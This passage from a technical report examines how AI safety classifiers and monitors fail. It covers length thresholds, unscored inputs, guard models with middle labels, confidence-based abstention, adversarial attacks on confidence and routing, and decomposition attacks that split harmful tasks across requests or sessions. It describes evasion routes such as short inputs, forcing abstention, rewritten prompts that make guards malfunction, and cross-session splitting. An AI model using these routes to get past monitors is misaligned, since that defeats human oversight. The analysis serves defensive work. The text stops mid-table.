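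At about six characters to a word, the last two limits come to roughly 60 and 80 words. The minimums differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that they depend more on each company's model and its tolerance for error than on any natural point at which text becomes long enough for a machine to judge. In 2023, *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* listed minimums for free tools ranging from 25 words to 1,000 characters. Limits can also differ within one company. Copyleaks' *AI Text Detector* gives a minimum of 255 characters for its programming interface, so a text of 300 characters is long enough for that interface but too short for the company's other route.

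Turnitin, whose software checks student work, raised its AI detector's minimum length from 150 words to 300 in May 2023 because the detector is more accurate on longer texts, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin's *AI writing detection model release notes* (2023) report that a bug removed the limit between December 6 and 15 of that year, and that the company cautioned customers about the scores given to shorter texts. The detector could already score short texts, but Turnitin had chosen not to show the results.

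#### Empty scores, zeros and errors

A missing score matters little to a teacher, who will read the essay anyway to mark it. An automated filter has no such reader, so the effect of a missing score depends on how the surrounding software handles it.

Copyleaks tells customers that a blank score means "not measured, never nothing found", but software can easily lose that distinction. Grammarly marks a request as completed even when the text was too short to score, so a program that checks only the status will treat the text as examined. If the program then replaces the empty score with zero, it will also record the text as clean.

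Pangram's *Inference API* has a similar problem. When a check fails because the input contains no valid text, the API returns an AI-written share of 0.0, the same value it returns for a wholly human text. The failed check can be identified by its failure status and its human-written share, which is also 0.0, but a program that reads only the AI share cannot distinguish the two cases. An explicit error like Deep AI Detector's is safer because a programmer has to decide how to handle it, although they may still decide to let the text through.

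Turnitin displays dashes for an unscored essay, which distinguishes it from a clean one but doesn't show why it has no score. UW-Superior's guide to the tool, *Canvas*, lists several possible reasons. The essay may be too short or too long, in an unsupported language or file type, or older than the university's use of the feature. An operator looking for deliberate use of short inputs would need a separate code for each reason, because a rise in short inputs could go unnoticed in the total number of unscored inputs.

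#### Labels for weak verdicts

A service can also give a verdict and mark it as weak. In 2023 Turnitin added an asterisk to scores below 20%, where false positives were more common. Turnitin had learned that educators disliked the idea of hiding these scores because it left them with less information for their own judgement. The company later hid them anyway, and according to UW-Superior's guide, results from 1% to 19% now appear as an asterisk with no number.

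GPTZero's *For Developers* states that each verdict is labelled high, medium or low confidence, and that high-confidence verdicts have an error rate below 1%. Quetext's *Why do AI detectors struggle with short texts?* advises caution with scores on texts shorter than 250 to 300 words, and suggests analysing a short passage together with more text.

A label of this kind gives the operator more choices than an empty score does. A safety monitor could send a short message with a weak "harmful" verdict to a stronger classifier and let one with a weak "safe" verdict through. But the label makes no difference if the operator's software reads only the verdict.

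#### Minimums and maximums in moderation

Filters for AI systems can also set a minimum length. Cloud APIM's *Characters count validation* describes one that blocks any message whose character count is outside a set range. The default minimum is zero, but the sample configuration uses a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 5,000. With those settings, an attacker gains nothing by sending a message of fewer than 10 characters, because it never reaches the model. But the filter would also block "yes", "go on" and "thanks", so a minimum like this is a poor fit for ordinary conversation.

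Moderation services more often publish a maximum length than a minimum. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a filter that detects attacks on language models and returns an error for any input over 10,000 characters. Microsoft's *QuickStart* gives the same figure as the default maximum for its text moderation. Google Cloud skips files and texts above 4 megabytes. Its filter for sensitive data accepts up to 130,000 tokens, and its filter for harmful content accepts up to 10,000. When a filter skips a text for exceeding the token limit, the result now includes a message giving that reason. Some limits concern the type of input. For example, OpenAI's *Moderation* covers text and images but not audio.

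An operator can handle a maximum length by splitting a long text into overlapping segments and screening each one. Google Cloud's real-time streaming mode accepts text of unlimited length, although its buffered streaming mode keeps the token limits. No similar method works for a text that is too short, because it contains too little evidence, so the operator has to find more elsewhere or accept a less reliable verdict.

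### A probe that scores texts of any length

A classifier can average its scores to reduce noise and still judge short texts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic uses as the first stage of a larger system. The probe is a simple formula that turns the main model's internal activity at each token into a harm score. It requires almost no extra computation because the model has already computed that activity.

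The training works as follows:

1. The probe gives each token in an exchange between a user and the model a score *z*.
2. From the sixteenth token onwards, the software averages the latest 16 scores.
3. Training compares each of these averages with the label of the whole exchange, harmful or harmless. It leaves out the first 15 positions, which do not have a full window of scores behind them.
4. If the whole exchange has fewer than 16 tokens, the software averages whatever scores there are and makes one prediction.

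In symbols, the average at position *t* is

*(z<sub>t</sub> + z<sub>t−1</sub> + … + z<sub>t−15</sub>) / 16*, for *t* ≥ 16.

The probe skips the early positions of a long exchange only during training, and the exchange still gets predictions from its later positions, so this is not a minimum-length rule. A short exchange has no later positions, so without the exception in step 4 the probe would never learn from short examples.

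Averaging token scores over a window keeps one unusual token from causing a whole text to be flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and then got worse. It likely got worse because longer windows dilute short harmful passages. For example, if eight harmful tokens with an average score of 1 appear among benign tokens that score 0, the average is 0.5 over a 16-token window but only 0.125 over a 64-token window.

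Training must also account for the probe judging a text before it is complete. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words, with only one turning harmful later. Because each label covers a whole exchange, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to positions where the probe's harm score is highest, which lets it treat the opening as harmless without penalty. In their tests on past attacks, the probe performed best with both this weighting and the averaging. The weighting probably affects short inputs too, since a complete short message can look just like the opening of a long one. The probe will tend to clear such a message rather than give it a middling score.

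#### The running average used in deployment

When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window. After each token, the software updates a single number:

*new average = (1 − a) · old average + a · latest score*

Here *a* is a fraction that sets how quickly old scores lose influence. Cunningham and colleagues chose this method for convenience, because the software stores one number instead of the last 16 scores. The method also produces a score from the first token, so even a one-token input gets a score.

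How useful that early score is depends on where the average starts, which Cunningham and colleagues do not report. Take *a* = 2/17, a common choice that gives the settled average the same noise as a 16-token window. With a threshold of 0.5 and the benign and harmful scores from the earlier example, a four-token input gives these results:

| How the average starts | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
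| At zero | 0.6% | 30% |
| At the first token's score | 24% | 76% |
| At zero, then divided by the total weight of the scores so far | 16% | 84% |

Starting the running average at zero has nearly the same effect as a minimum length. A single harmful token has only a 0.06% chance of being flagged. The monitor would still log a score below the threshold, so the operator would count the input as judged safe, and coverage would appear to be 100%. A team that replaces a minimum length with a running average should therefore test recall separately on very short inputs.

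The model's activity at each token reflects all the text before it, which gives Anthropic's probe an advantage that the example leaves out. Even the first word of an answer carries information about the request. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers trying to obtain dangerous information, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Cunningham and colleagues do not break this result down by length.

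### Lowering the limit: gene-synthesis orders

Regulators outside AI have also had to deal with people who stay below a size threshold. Companies that make DNA to order compare requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and toxins. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance that based this comparison on stretches of 200 base pairs. Customers can join shorter pieces into longer ones, so a minimum length for screening leaves a gap.

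In its October 2023 revision, the department planned to lower the figure to 50 starting in October 2026. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy adopted the same timetable in its April 2024 framework, which covers purchases by federally funded researchers. An executive order in May 2025 put the timetable in doubt by requiring the office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. Readers who need the limit now in force can check the current federal documents.

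A company can lower the limit without any information about the customer or earlier orders. The main drawback is more false matches, because harmless organisms share short stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives more often than they share long ones. A company that screens shorter stretches therefore has to examine more innocent orders.

Monitors have the same drawback. In the averaging example, an operator who lowers the minimum from 16 tokens to 4 and keeps the threshold at 0.5 will flag 16% of benign four-token messages. Raising the threshold to 1.0 lowers that to 2.3%, but the classifier misses half of harmful four-token messages.

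Lowering the limit also adds less protection for text than for DNA. Cutting it from 200 base pairs to 50 forces someone avoiding it to use about four times as many pieces, and joining DNA takes laboratory work, while joining text takes almost no effort. If each piece is harmless by itself, as in a decomposition attack, a classifier that sees only one piece can't detect the attack, whatever the limit.

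### Adding up the pieces and penalising splitting: cash reports

Under rules that implement the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer could avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, so a bank must treat multiple cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. For example, if a bank knows that a customer made four $3,000 cash deposits in one business day, it must treat them as a single deposit of $12,000.

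Combining scores across messages can help a monitor considerably. Suppose a benign user sends 16 messages of four tokens each. If the classifier scores each message separately with a threshold of 1.0, it will wrongly flag at least one 31% of the time. If it averages all 64 tokens and uses a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate is 0.003%. It misses harmful text with a mean score of 1 throughout at the same rate.

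The combined average does worse than individual scoring when only one of the 16 messages is harmful. That message raises the average to about 0.06, far below the threshold, but the classifier would have had a 50% chance of flagging it if it had scored that message by itself. An operator who combines messages should therefore also keep scoring each one individually.

To add up the pieces of a request split across messages, an operator must store earlier messages or their scores and know which ones belong together. This takes memory and computing time, and requires keeping records about users who have done nothing wrong. The operator must also decide when to reset the total. A monitor that resets with each conversation would miss pieces spread over several conversations.

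US law has covered part of that gap since 1986 by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. The offence depends on the person's purpose, so it also covers deposits made on different days. Banks must separately report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including those that appear designed to avoid the $10,000 rule. Splitting can draw attention to money that would otherwise have required only a routine form.

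Purpose is hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, which made convictions easier but exposed people with no other crime to hide to prosecution. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service had enforced the law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. Two years later, Congress limited the agency's seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had split up to hide another crime.

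The operator of an AI service can warn, slow down or suspend a user who seems to be splitting a task to avoid a monitor. It would face the same problem of judging the user's purpose, since people often send short messages and work through tasks in small steps. Penalizing short messages alone would mostly affect users who aren't trying to avoid the monitor, so the operator would need evidence that the pieces form a harmful whole, which again means keeping and combining them. The penalty also comes after at least some of the pieces have got through, and it deters only people who have something to lose. Banks must verify their customers' identities, but a suspended user of an AI service may be able to return under a new account.

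## Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

A safety classifier can be uncertain about a message even when the message is long enough to judge. The message may be borderline under the policy, as when someone asks how a poison works without giving a reason. Or it may be unlike the training data, as when a classifier trained mostly on English receives a message in Arabic. The classifier may give both messages the same intermediate score, but the two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies.

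### Two causes of low confidence

Researchers call uncertainty about ambiguous inputs aleatoric and uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs epistemic. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* illustrates the first with a handwritten character that could be a 5 or an S, and the second with a person judging by appearance whether a mushroom is poisonous. Studying mushrooms would help that person, but seeing more handwriting would do little to settle which character the writer intended.

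Suppose 30% of the people who send a particular request mean harm, and nothing in the text distinguishes them from the rest. A classifier's estimate of that share has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with 10 labelled examples and 1.4 points with 1,000. Even with the larger sample, "safe" is the more likely label but is wrong 30% of the time. Reducing that error takes information from outside the message, such as the user's earlier requests, or a policy on how to treat everyone who asks.

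More training data helps much more with unfamiliar inputs than with ambiguous ones. The Qwen team at Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models (language models trained as safety classifiers), on 1.19 million examples, including translations into 15 additional languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen3Guard with other guard models on prompts in many languages. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and have a maximum of 100.

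| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

If all of WildGuard's flags in Arabic were correct, its F1 of 17.3 would mean that it caught only about 9% of the harmful prompts. Arabic made up less than 5% of Qwen3Guard's training data, yet the model's Arabic score is within four points of its English score, probably in part because the team built it on a multilingual model.

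Specialist vocabulary causes similar trouble. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and a general-purpose guard may not recognise a request to conceal one as harmful. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, trained a guard on about 20,000 examples from finance, medicine and law alongside general ones. On an expert-labelled test set, it beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. Three language models labelled the training data, and Choi and colleagues kept an example only if at least two agreed on the category of harm. This filter removed 4.8% of the generated specialist examples, so the guard learned unfamiliar terms but was not trained on many of the most ambiguous cases.

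An unfamiliar input does not always produce low confidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* tested whether six networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles were less certain about handwritten digits than about ordinary photographs. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Entropy separated the digits from the photographs with an AUC of 0.94 for the best network and 0.60 for the worst, which is little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

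Operators can better distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones by comparing several classifiers trained separately. If five classifiers all put the probability of harm near 0.5, the input is probably ambiguous. If their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9, the average may also be 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The operator could ask the user for context in the first case, and translate the message or collect more examples in the second. Running five classifiers takes more compute than running one, and most guards return a single score.

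### Guard models with a middle label

Some guards have a separate label for borderline content. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which 12 annotators labelled conversations between people and a language model. Annotators could mark an ambiguous conversation "Needs Caution", so that a system would not have to treat it as unsafe and block it. About 13% of the labels were "Needs Caution". Annotators agreed about 74% of the time.

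The Nvidia team then trained two versions of Llama Guard on the data, a defensive one trained to treat "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a permissive one trained to treat it as safe. The table compares them by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and by AUPRC. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it measures how well a model ranks harmful content above benign.

| Test set | AUPRC, defensive | AUPRC, permissive | F1, defensive | F1, permissive |
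|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| ToxicChat | 0.699 | 0.703 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The defensive and permissive versions rank content almost equally well, but they differ in where they separate safe from unsafe. Which version scores higher on a test set depends on where its makers put that boundary. The choice made little difference on 100 prompts about severe harms, where the defensive version caught all of them and the permissive version caught 98.

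Evaluators must also choose whether to count ambiguous items as safe or unsafe. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations on Aegis always count them as unsafe. The test set has 639 unsafe items and 148 ambiguous ones, so a permissive guard that flagged exactly the unsafe items would have a recall of 81% and an F1 of 0.90. If evaluators counted the ambiguous items as safe, a defensive guard that flagged exactly the unsafe and ambiguous items would also have an F1 of 0.90, because of its 148 false alarms.

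#### How Qwen3Guard learned what is controversial

Qwen3Guard returns "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which policy applies. Few of the original examples had this label, so the Qwen team generated it:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, train two sets of models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one set flags more content than the other.
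3. Run both on the other half. Where they disagree, label the example "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The team then used a larger model to correct labelling errors. In effect, this method finds inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe, much like those between the two thresholds in Chow's rule, but it does not establish why they are there. Two models may disagree because reasonable policies differ, or because neither was trained on enough similar text.

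#### Strict and loose modes are default actions

An operator who runs Qwen3Guard in strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and one who runs it in loose mode treats it as safe. If the system blocks what the guard calls unsafe, these modes are the "block" and "allow" defaults under other names. The F1 scores of the 8B model on English prompts show how much depends on the setting:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
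|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 over seven English test sets, but it uses the better-scoring mode for each set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. An operator has to choose a mode for live traffic without labels that show which would score better. The middle label is still useful because it lets the operator match the guard to a policy. On ToxicChat, a 4B model trained without the label scored 71.1, while one trained with it scored 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode.

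Loose mode also makes an attacker's task easier, because a harmful request only has to look debatable, rather than safe, to get through. Performance drops much more in some languages than in others. On the multilingual test, switching the 8B model from strict to loose lowers its F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, but from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. The guard evidently labels many more harmful Arabic prompts "controversial" than English ones. The Arabic prompts may be milder, but the guard may also be applying a label meant for policy disputes when its uncertainty comes from the language.

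The risk is lower if a second classifier checks the model's answer. The Qwen team found that labels vary more across test sets for prompts than for responses. The team thinks the likely reason is that some test sets are designed to allow borderline prompts, on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others are designed to block them at the source. An operator who relies on the later check can use a looser setting for prompts if that check is strict.

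Both modes turn every "controversial" label into a verdict, so coverage appears to be 100%. Operators who log the original label can still see how much harmful traffic falls into the middle category, and can escalate those inputs or ask for more context instead. The Aegis variants are less flexible because their training fixes how they treat the middle category, so changing that means switching models.

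### How well confidence identifies errors

A guard without a middle label can still abstain when its confidence is low. Hu's Safety-Flag, published in September 2026, tests how well that works. It combines seven existing benchmarks, each cut to about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful and half benign. The benchmarks cover general harms, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, moral judgements, adversarial prompts, offensive dialogue and veiled hostility to groups. Six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards classified the same items. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer.

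The table gives the results for the general-purpose models. The last three columns give each model's error rate on the items it judges when it judges all of them, only the 80% it is most confident about, and only the half it is most confident about.

| Model | Benign flagged | Harmful missed | Error, all | Error, top 80% | Error, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
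| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Abstaining at random would leave the error rate unchanged on average, so the drop in each row shows that confidence carries some information about errors. At half coverage, the error rate falls by 7 percentage points for OLMo, the smallest drop, and by 13.5 for Mistral, the largest. OLMo is still wrong on a quarter of the items in its more confident half, and sending the other half to people would not catch those errors.

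#### Calibration changes the numbers but not the order

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, with gaps from 0.126 to 0.368. The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's score *z* by a constant *T* before turning it into a probability:

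*p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z/T</sup>)*

Hu fitted one *T* for each model on half of the items and tested it on the rest. The fitted values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With Gemma's value of 6.2, a stated confidence of 99% becomes 68%. Dividing every score by the same *T* doesn't change the verdicts or the order of confidence. An operator who abstains on the fifth of inputs with the lowest confidence therefore abstains on the same inputs as before.

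Scaling changes how often a classifier abstains if the operator keeps a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose Gemma abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%. After scaling, only inputs with an original confidence of at least 99.9999% would stay above that threshold. Gemma would abstain far more often, and if the system allows the inputs it abstains on, far more would pass unjudged. The operator therefore has to change the threshold along with the scale. Scaling also matters for Chow's rule, which needs accurate probabilities.

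A low average calibration error can also hide poor calibration on harmful items. OLMo had the lowest average of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but its error was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. For all six models, asking for a stated confidence from 1 to 10 gave better calibration than using internal probabilities but was worse at ranking errors. An operator choosing a signal for abstention should therefore compare error rates at the intended coverage rather than calibration.

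#### Dedicated guards

The four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which flagged 33% of benign items on average. This comparison leaves out the benchmark of moral judgements, which the guards' policies do not cover.

| Guard | Benign flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% |

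ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the model missed most of the harmful items in the broadest benchmark. To the operator, such a miss looks like any other "safe" verdict. A guard's list of covered harms is as important as its confidence score, because content outside the list can pass without abstention. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with two of the benchmarks.

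#### Limits of the benchmark

The main models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and are much less capable than those available in late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Two newer commercial models served as references. The more recent, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of benign items and missed 19% of harmful ones. It does not provide the probabilities needed for the main tests of confidence.

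The verdicts also depended on how Hu laid out the question. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed the more common error from misses to false alarms, or the reverse, in 4 of 12 tests. In the most extreme case, OLMo's miss rate on moral judgements fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. An operator who changes the wording or layout of a guard's instructions needs to measure its error rates again.

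Safety-Flag provides less evidence on ambiguous content than on clear cases. For one benchmark, where people rated toxicity from 1 to 5, it drops every item rated 3. All items are single messages or short exchanges in English. It also does not test attackers who target the confidence score, so its selective risks reflect only ordinary errors.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can raise a classifier's confidence to hide its errors, or lower it to force an abstention.

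*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* measures how far an attacker can move a classifier's uncertainty by making small changes to an image. Its measure, the uncertainty span, is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy the attacker can reach, where higher entropy means more uncertainty. The paper covers 23 image classifiers built with adversarial training, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. For networks that sort photographs into ten categories, the average span ran from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network on which the attack was unreliable. The highest possible entropy with ten categories is about 2.3, so an attacker had some control over the uncertainty of even the best of these networks.

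The paper argues that adversarial training protects confidence as well as verdicts. With two classes, uncertainty is greatest exactly where the verdict flips, so a network that keeps attackers from flipping its verdict also keeps them from reaching maximum uncertainty. Adversarial training also makes a network less confident in general. If the true probability is *z* and an attacker can shift the output by *β*, the best output under the paper's assumptions is

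*z − β(2z − 1)*

For *z* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.1, that is 0.82. An attacker must then move further to reach high confidence, but the protection is uneven. The network with the widest span classified 64% of attacked images correctly, compared with 52% for one with a much narrower span.

#### Misleading the component that chooses who decides

Some systems have a router that sends each input either to the main model or to one of several experts. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that target the router and leave the experts unchanged. The first makes the router choose badly, whichever bad choice that is, and the second steers inputs to an expert the attacker has picked. The attacker might pick an expert known to be weak, or one who is paid per case and shares the money with the attacker.

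When a filter allows any input it abstains on, making it abstain is much like sending the input to an expert who calls everything safe. In both cases, the attacker succeeds without changing any competent judge's verdict.

### Training against these attacks

Montreuil and colleagues also proposed a defence called SARD, which penalises the router during training when small changes to an input alter the differences between its scores for the available judges. The table compares the whole system's accuracy with SARD and with an earlier router trained without this penalty. The test used images from 100 categories and simulated experts who were each reliable on some categories.

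| Condition | Earlier router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack towards any bad choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack towards the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The defence lowers performance by almost six percentage points when nobody attacks, but the loss was close to zero in two other tests. In object detection, the earlier router's standard accuracy score fell from 44.4 without an attack to 9.7 under the general attack, while SARD's fell from 43.9 to 39.0. In predicting house prices, SARD had the same error as the earlier router without an attack, and its error barely rose under attack. The theory and tests assume that the altered input misleads only the router and that the experts answer as if they had seen the original, but a rewritten message could mislead both.

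*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found that better accuracy under attack can come with less reliable confidence estimates. It compared six existing adversarial training methods and measured how well uncertainty separated errors from correct answers. One newer method had a higher average of clean and attacked accuracy than basic adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%), but a worse score for selective errors (8.00 against 7.85). This score averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong over every level of coverage, so lower is better.

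This result makes the finding about uncertainty spans less reassuring. A network can have a narrow span because its uncertainty is moderate on every input. An attacker then has little room to change the network's confidence, but that confidence also gives an operator little help in finding errors.

The alternative that Sournac and colleagues propose, evidential adversarial training, makes the network report how much evidence it has as well as which answer it favours. For each class *c*, the network outputs an amount of evidence *e<sub>c</sub>*, and

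*α<sub>c</sub> = e<sub>c</sub> + 1*, *S = sum of all α<sub>c</sub>*, *probability of c = α<sub>c</sub> / S*

With two classes, *α* values of 9 and 1 give the first class a probability of 90%, and so do values of 90 and 10. The second pair has ten times the total strength *S*, so the network has more support for the same probability. In each round of training, an attack searches for the small change to the image that most shifts the logarithms of these values, and the network learns to keep them stable.

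In tests on ten categories of photograph, the method raised the average of accuracy on clean and attacked images to 71.84%, from 70.29% for the best earlier method. It also lowered the score for selective errors from 7.68 to 6.52. But with the simplest preparation of the training images, it was slightly less accurate on attacked images than the best rival, classifying 55.4% correctly compared with 56.2%.

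These gains depend on what the system does when the classifier abstains. In one comparison, three of the earlier methods could keep errors under attack to 5% only by classifying 18% to 26% of the images and abstaining on the rest. If the system allowed those inputs by default, at least 74% of the attacker's inputs would pass without a verdict.

### From images to text

Most measurements of attacks and defences come from image classification, where an attacker makes tiny changes to pixels and the defender can search the same small range of changes during training. Changes to text have no equally natural limit. An attacker can translate a request, which replaces every word but leaves the harm intact, so robustness to small changes guarantees little. Developers could apply similar training to a language model's numerical representations of words, but they would have to test separately whether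 it helps against translation, jargon or unusual formats.

The weakness does appear in text. Ghosh and colleagues tested guards with only 30 prompts that another language model had rewritten to evade them. The attack worked on Llama Guard 67% of the time before the team trained it on the Aegis data and 33% afterwards. Most of the jailbreaks they tried seemed to make the guard malfunction rather than label the prompt safe. Some guards repeated a word until they reached their length limit, and others produced nonsense or nothing. The team scored the attacks by searching the guard's output for "unsafe", "Needs Caution" or a category of harm, so an empty output presumably counted as a successful attack.

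A permissive default would treat it the same way, while a system that blocks or escalates when it finds no valid verdict would stop these inputs. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that malformed output could help reveal an attack, but they did not measure how many attacks a rule based on this would catch or how often it would stop harmless messages.

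## Splitting a harmful task into small pieces

An attacker can spread a harmful task over several requests, each of which a classifier has good reason to let through. Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack. For a harmful aim *h* and a sequence of requests *q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>k</sub>*, they set two conditions:

- The requests together achieve *h*.
- No single request achieves *h*.

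A piece can be a long, clear question that many people ask for innocent reasons. The harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues used had three to thirteen pieces each, with a median of seven.

An ordinary jailbreak gets a model to give an answer it should refuse to give. In a decomposition attack, each answer may be acceptable on its own, and the harm comes from combining them, often outside the service. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the label "harmful" to the attacker's overall aim rather than to any one request.

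Attackers already split harmful tasks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who broke their attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes attackers who split risky work across sessions and files. In both cases the attackers also made false claims about their authority, so neither account shows how much the splitting alone contributed.

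### The limit on any test that sees one piece

Suppose a monitor sees one request at a time and flags every request in some set *A*. Let *D* be the distribution of the attacker's pieces and *B* the distribution of benign requests. The monitor's recall on the pieces is then *D(A)*, and its false-positive rate is *B(A)*. Total variation distance is the largest such gap over all sets, so

*recall − false-positive rate = D(A) − B(A) ≤ TV(D, B)*

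This holds for every classifier, no matter how capable. The best possible classifier flags exactly the requests that are more common among the pieces than in benign traffic, and its recall exceeds its false-positive rate by the full distance between the two distributions.

If the distance is 0.1, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of pieces. For a monitor to achieve the 85% recall and 9% false-positive rate in this report's first example, the distance would have to be at least 0.76. An attacker can often reduce the distance by using pieces that benign users also request.

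A small distance helps the attacker here, whereas in PQ learning it helped the operator. The limit still applies when the system can abstain. If *A* contains every request that the system blocks, escalates or returns for clarification, the share of pieces in *A* can exceed the share of benign requests in *A* by no more than the distance. A reviewer can do better only with information from outside the piece.

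The distance also limits AUC. At a false-positive rate of *x*, recall is at most *x + t*, where *t* is the distance, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging over all values of *x* gives

*AUC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2*

With a distance of 0.1, no classifier that sees one piece can have an AUC above 0.595.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that every piece of an attack has some feature that 61% of benign requests also have, such as a technical subject. Seeing the feature multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.65, which is 1 divided by 0.606. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the pieces are independent, then after *n* pieces

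*odds = 1.65<sup>n</sup> / 1,000* and *probability = odds / (1 + odds)*

The last column of the table applies the earlier thresholds from Chow's rule: allow below 0.002, block above 0.8 and review in between. These thresholds come from setting the loss at 100 for a miss and 0.2 for a review.

| Pieces judged together | Odds multiplied by | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.00165 | Allow |
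| 2 | 2.7 | 0.0027 | Review |
| 5 | 12 | 0.012 | Review |
| 10 | 150 | 0.13 | Review |
| 17 | 4,980 | 0.83 | Block |

A monitor that judges ten pieces separately allows all ten. Each decision is correct given the information available to the monitor, since allowing one piece has an expected loss of 0.165 and a review has a loss of 0.2. But allowing the whole set has an expected loss of 13. A monitor that combined the evidence would trigger a review when the second piece arrived.

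In this example, the limit also changes with the number of pieces. A monitor that flagged every request with the feature would catch all the pieces but also flag 61% of benign requests, so the distance for one request is 0.39. Only 0.67% of benign users would send ten such requests in a row, so the distance for ten requests is 0.99. Out of 1,000 benign users and one attacker, a monitor that flagged users after ten such requests in a row would flag the attacker and about seven benign users.

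Independence is a strong assumption, because people often ask several related questions. If every benign user who starts on a technical subject stays on it, ten requests are no more informative than one, and the probability of harm stays at 0.00165. The calculation can also understate the evidence, for example when each of the ten requests is as common in benign traffic as in attacks but all ten almost never come from the same benign user.

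Liao and colleagues measured how seeing extra pieces of a task affects a guard's ability to detect harmful tasks. They used general-purpose models as guards, showed them a piece along with others chosen at random from the same task, and asked whether the piece belonged to a harmful task. The table gives recall on harmful tasks.

| Model | Two pieces | Four pieces | Six pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
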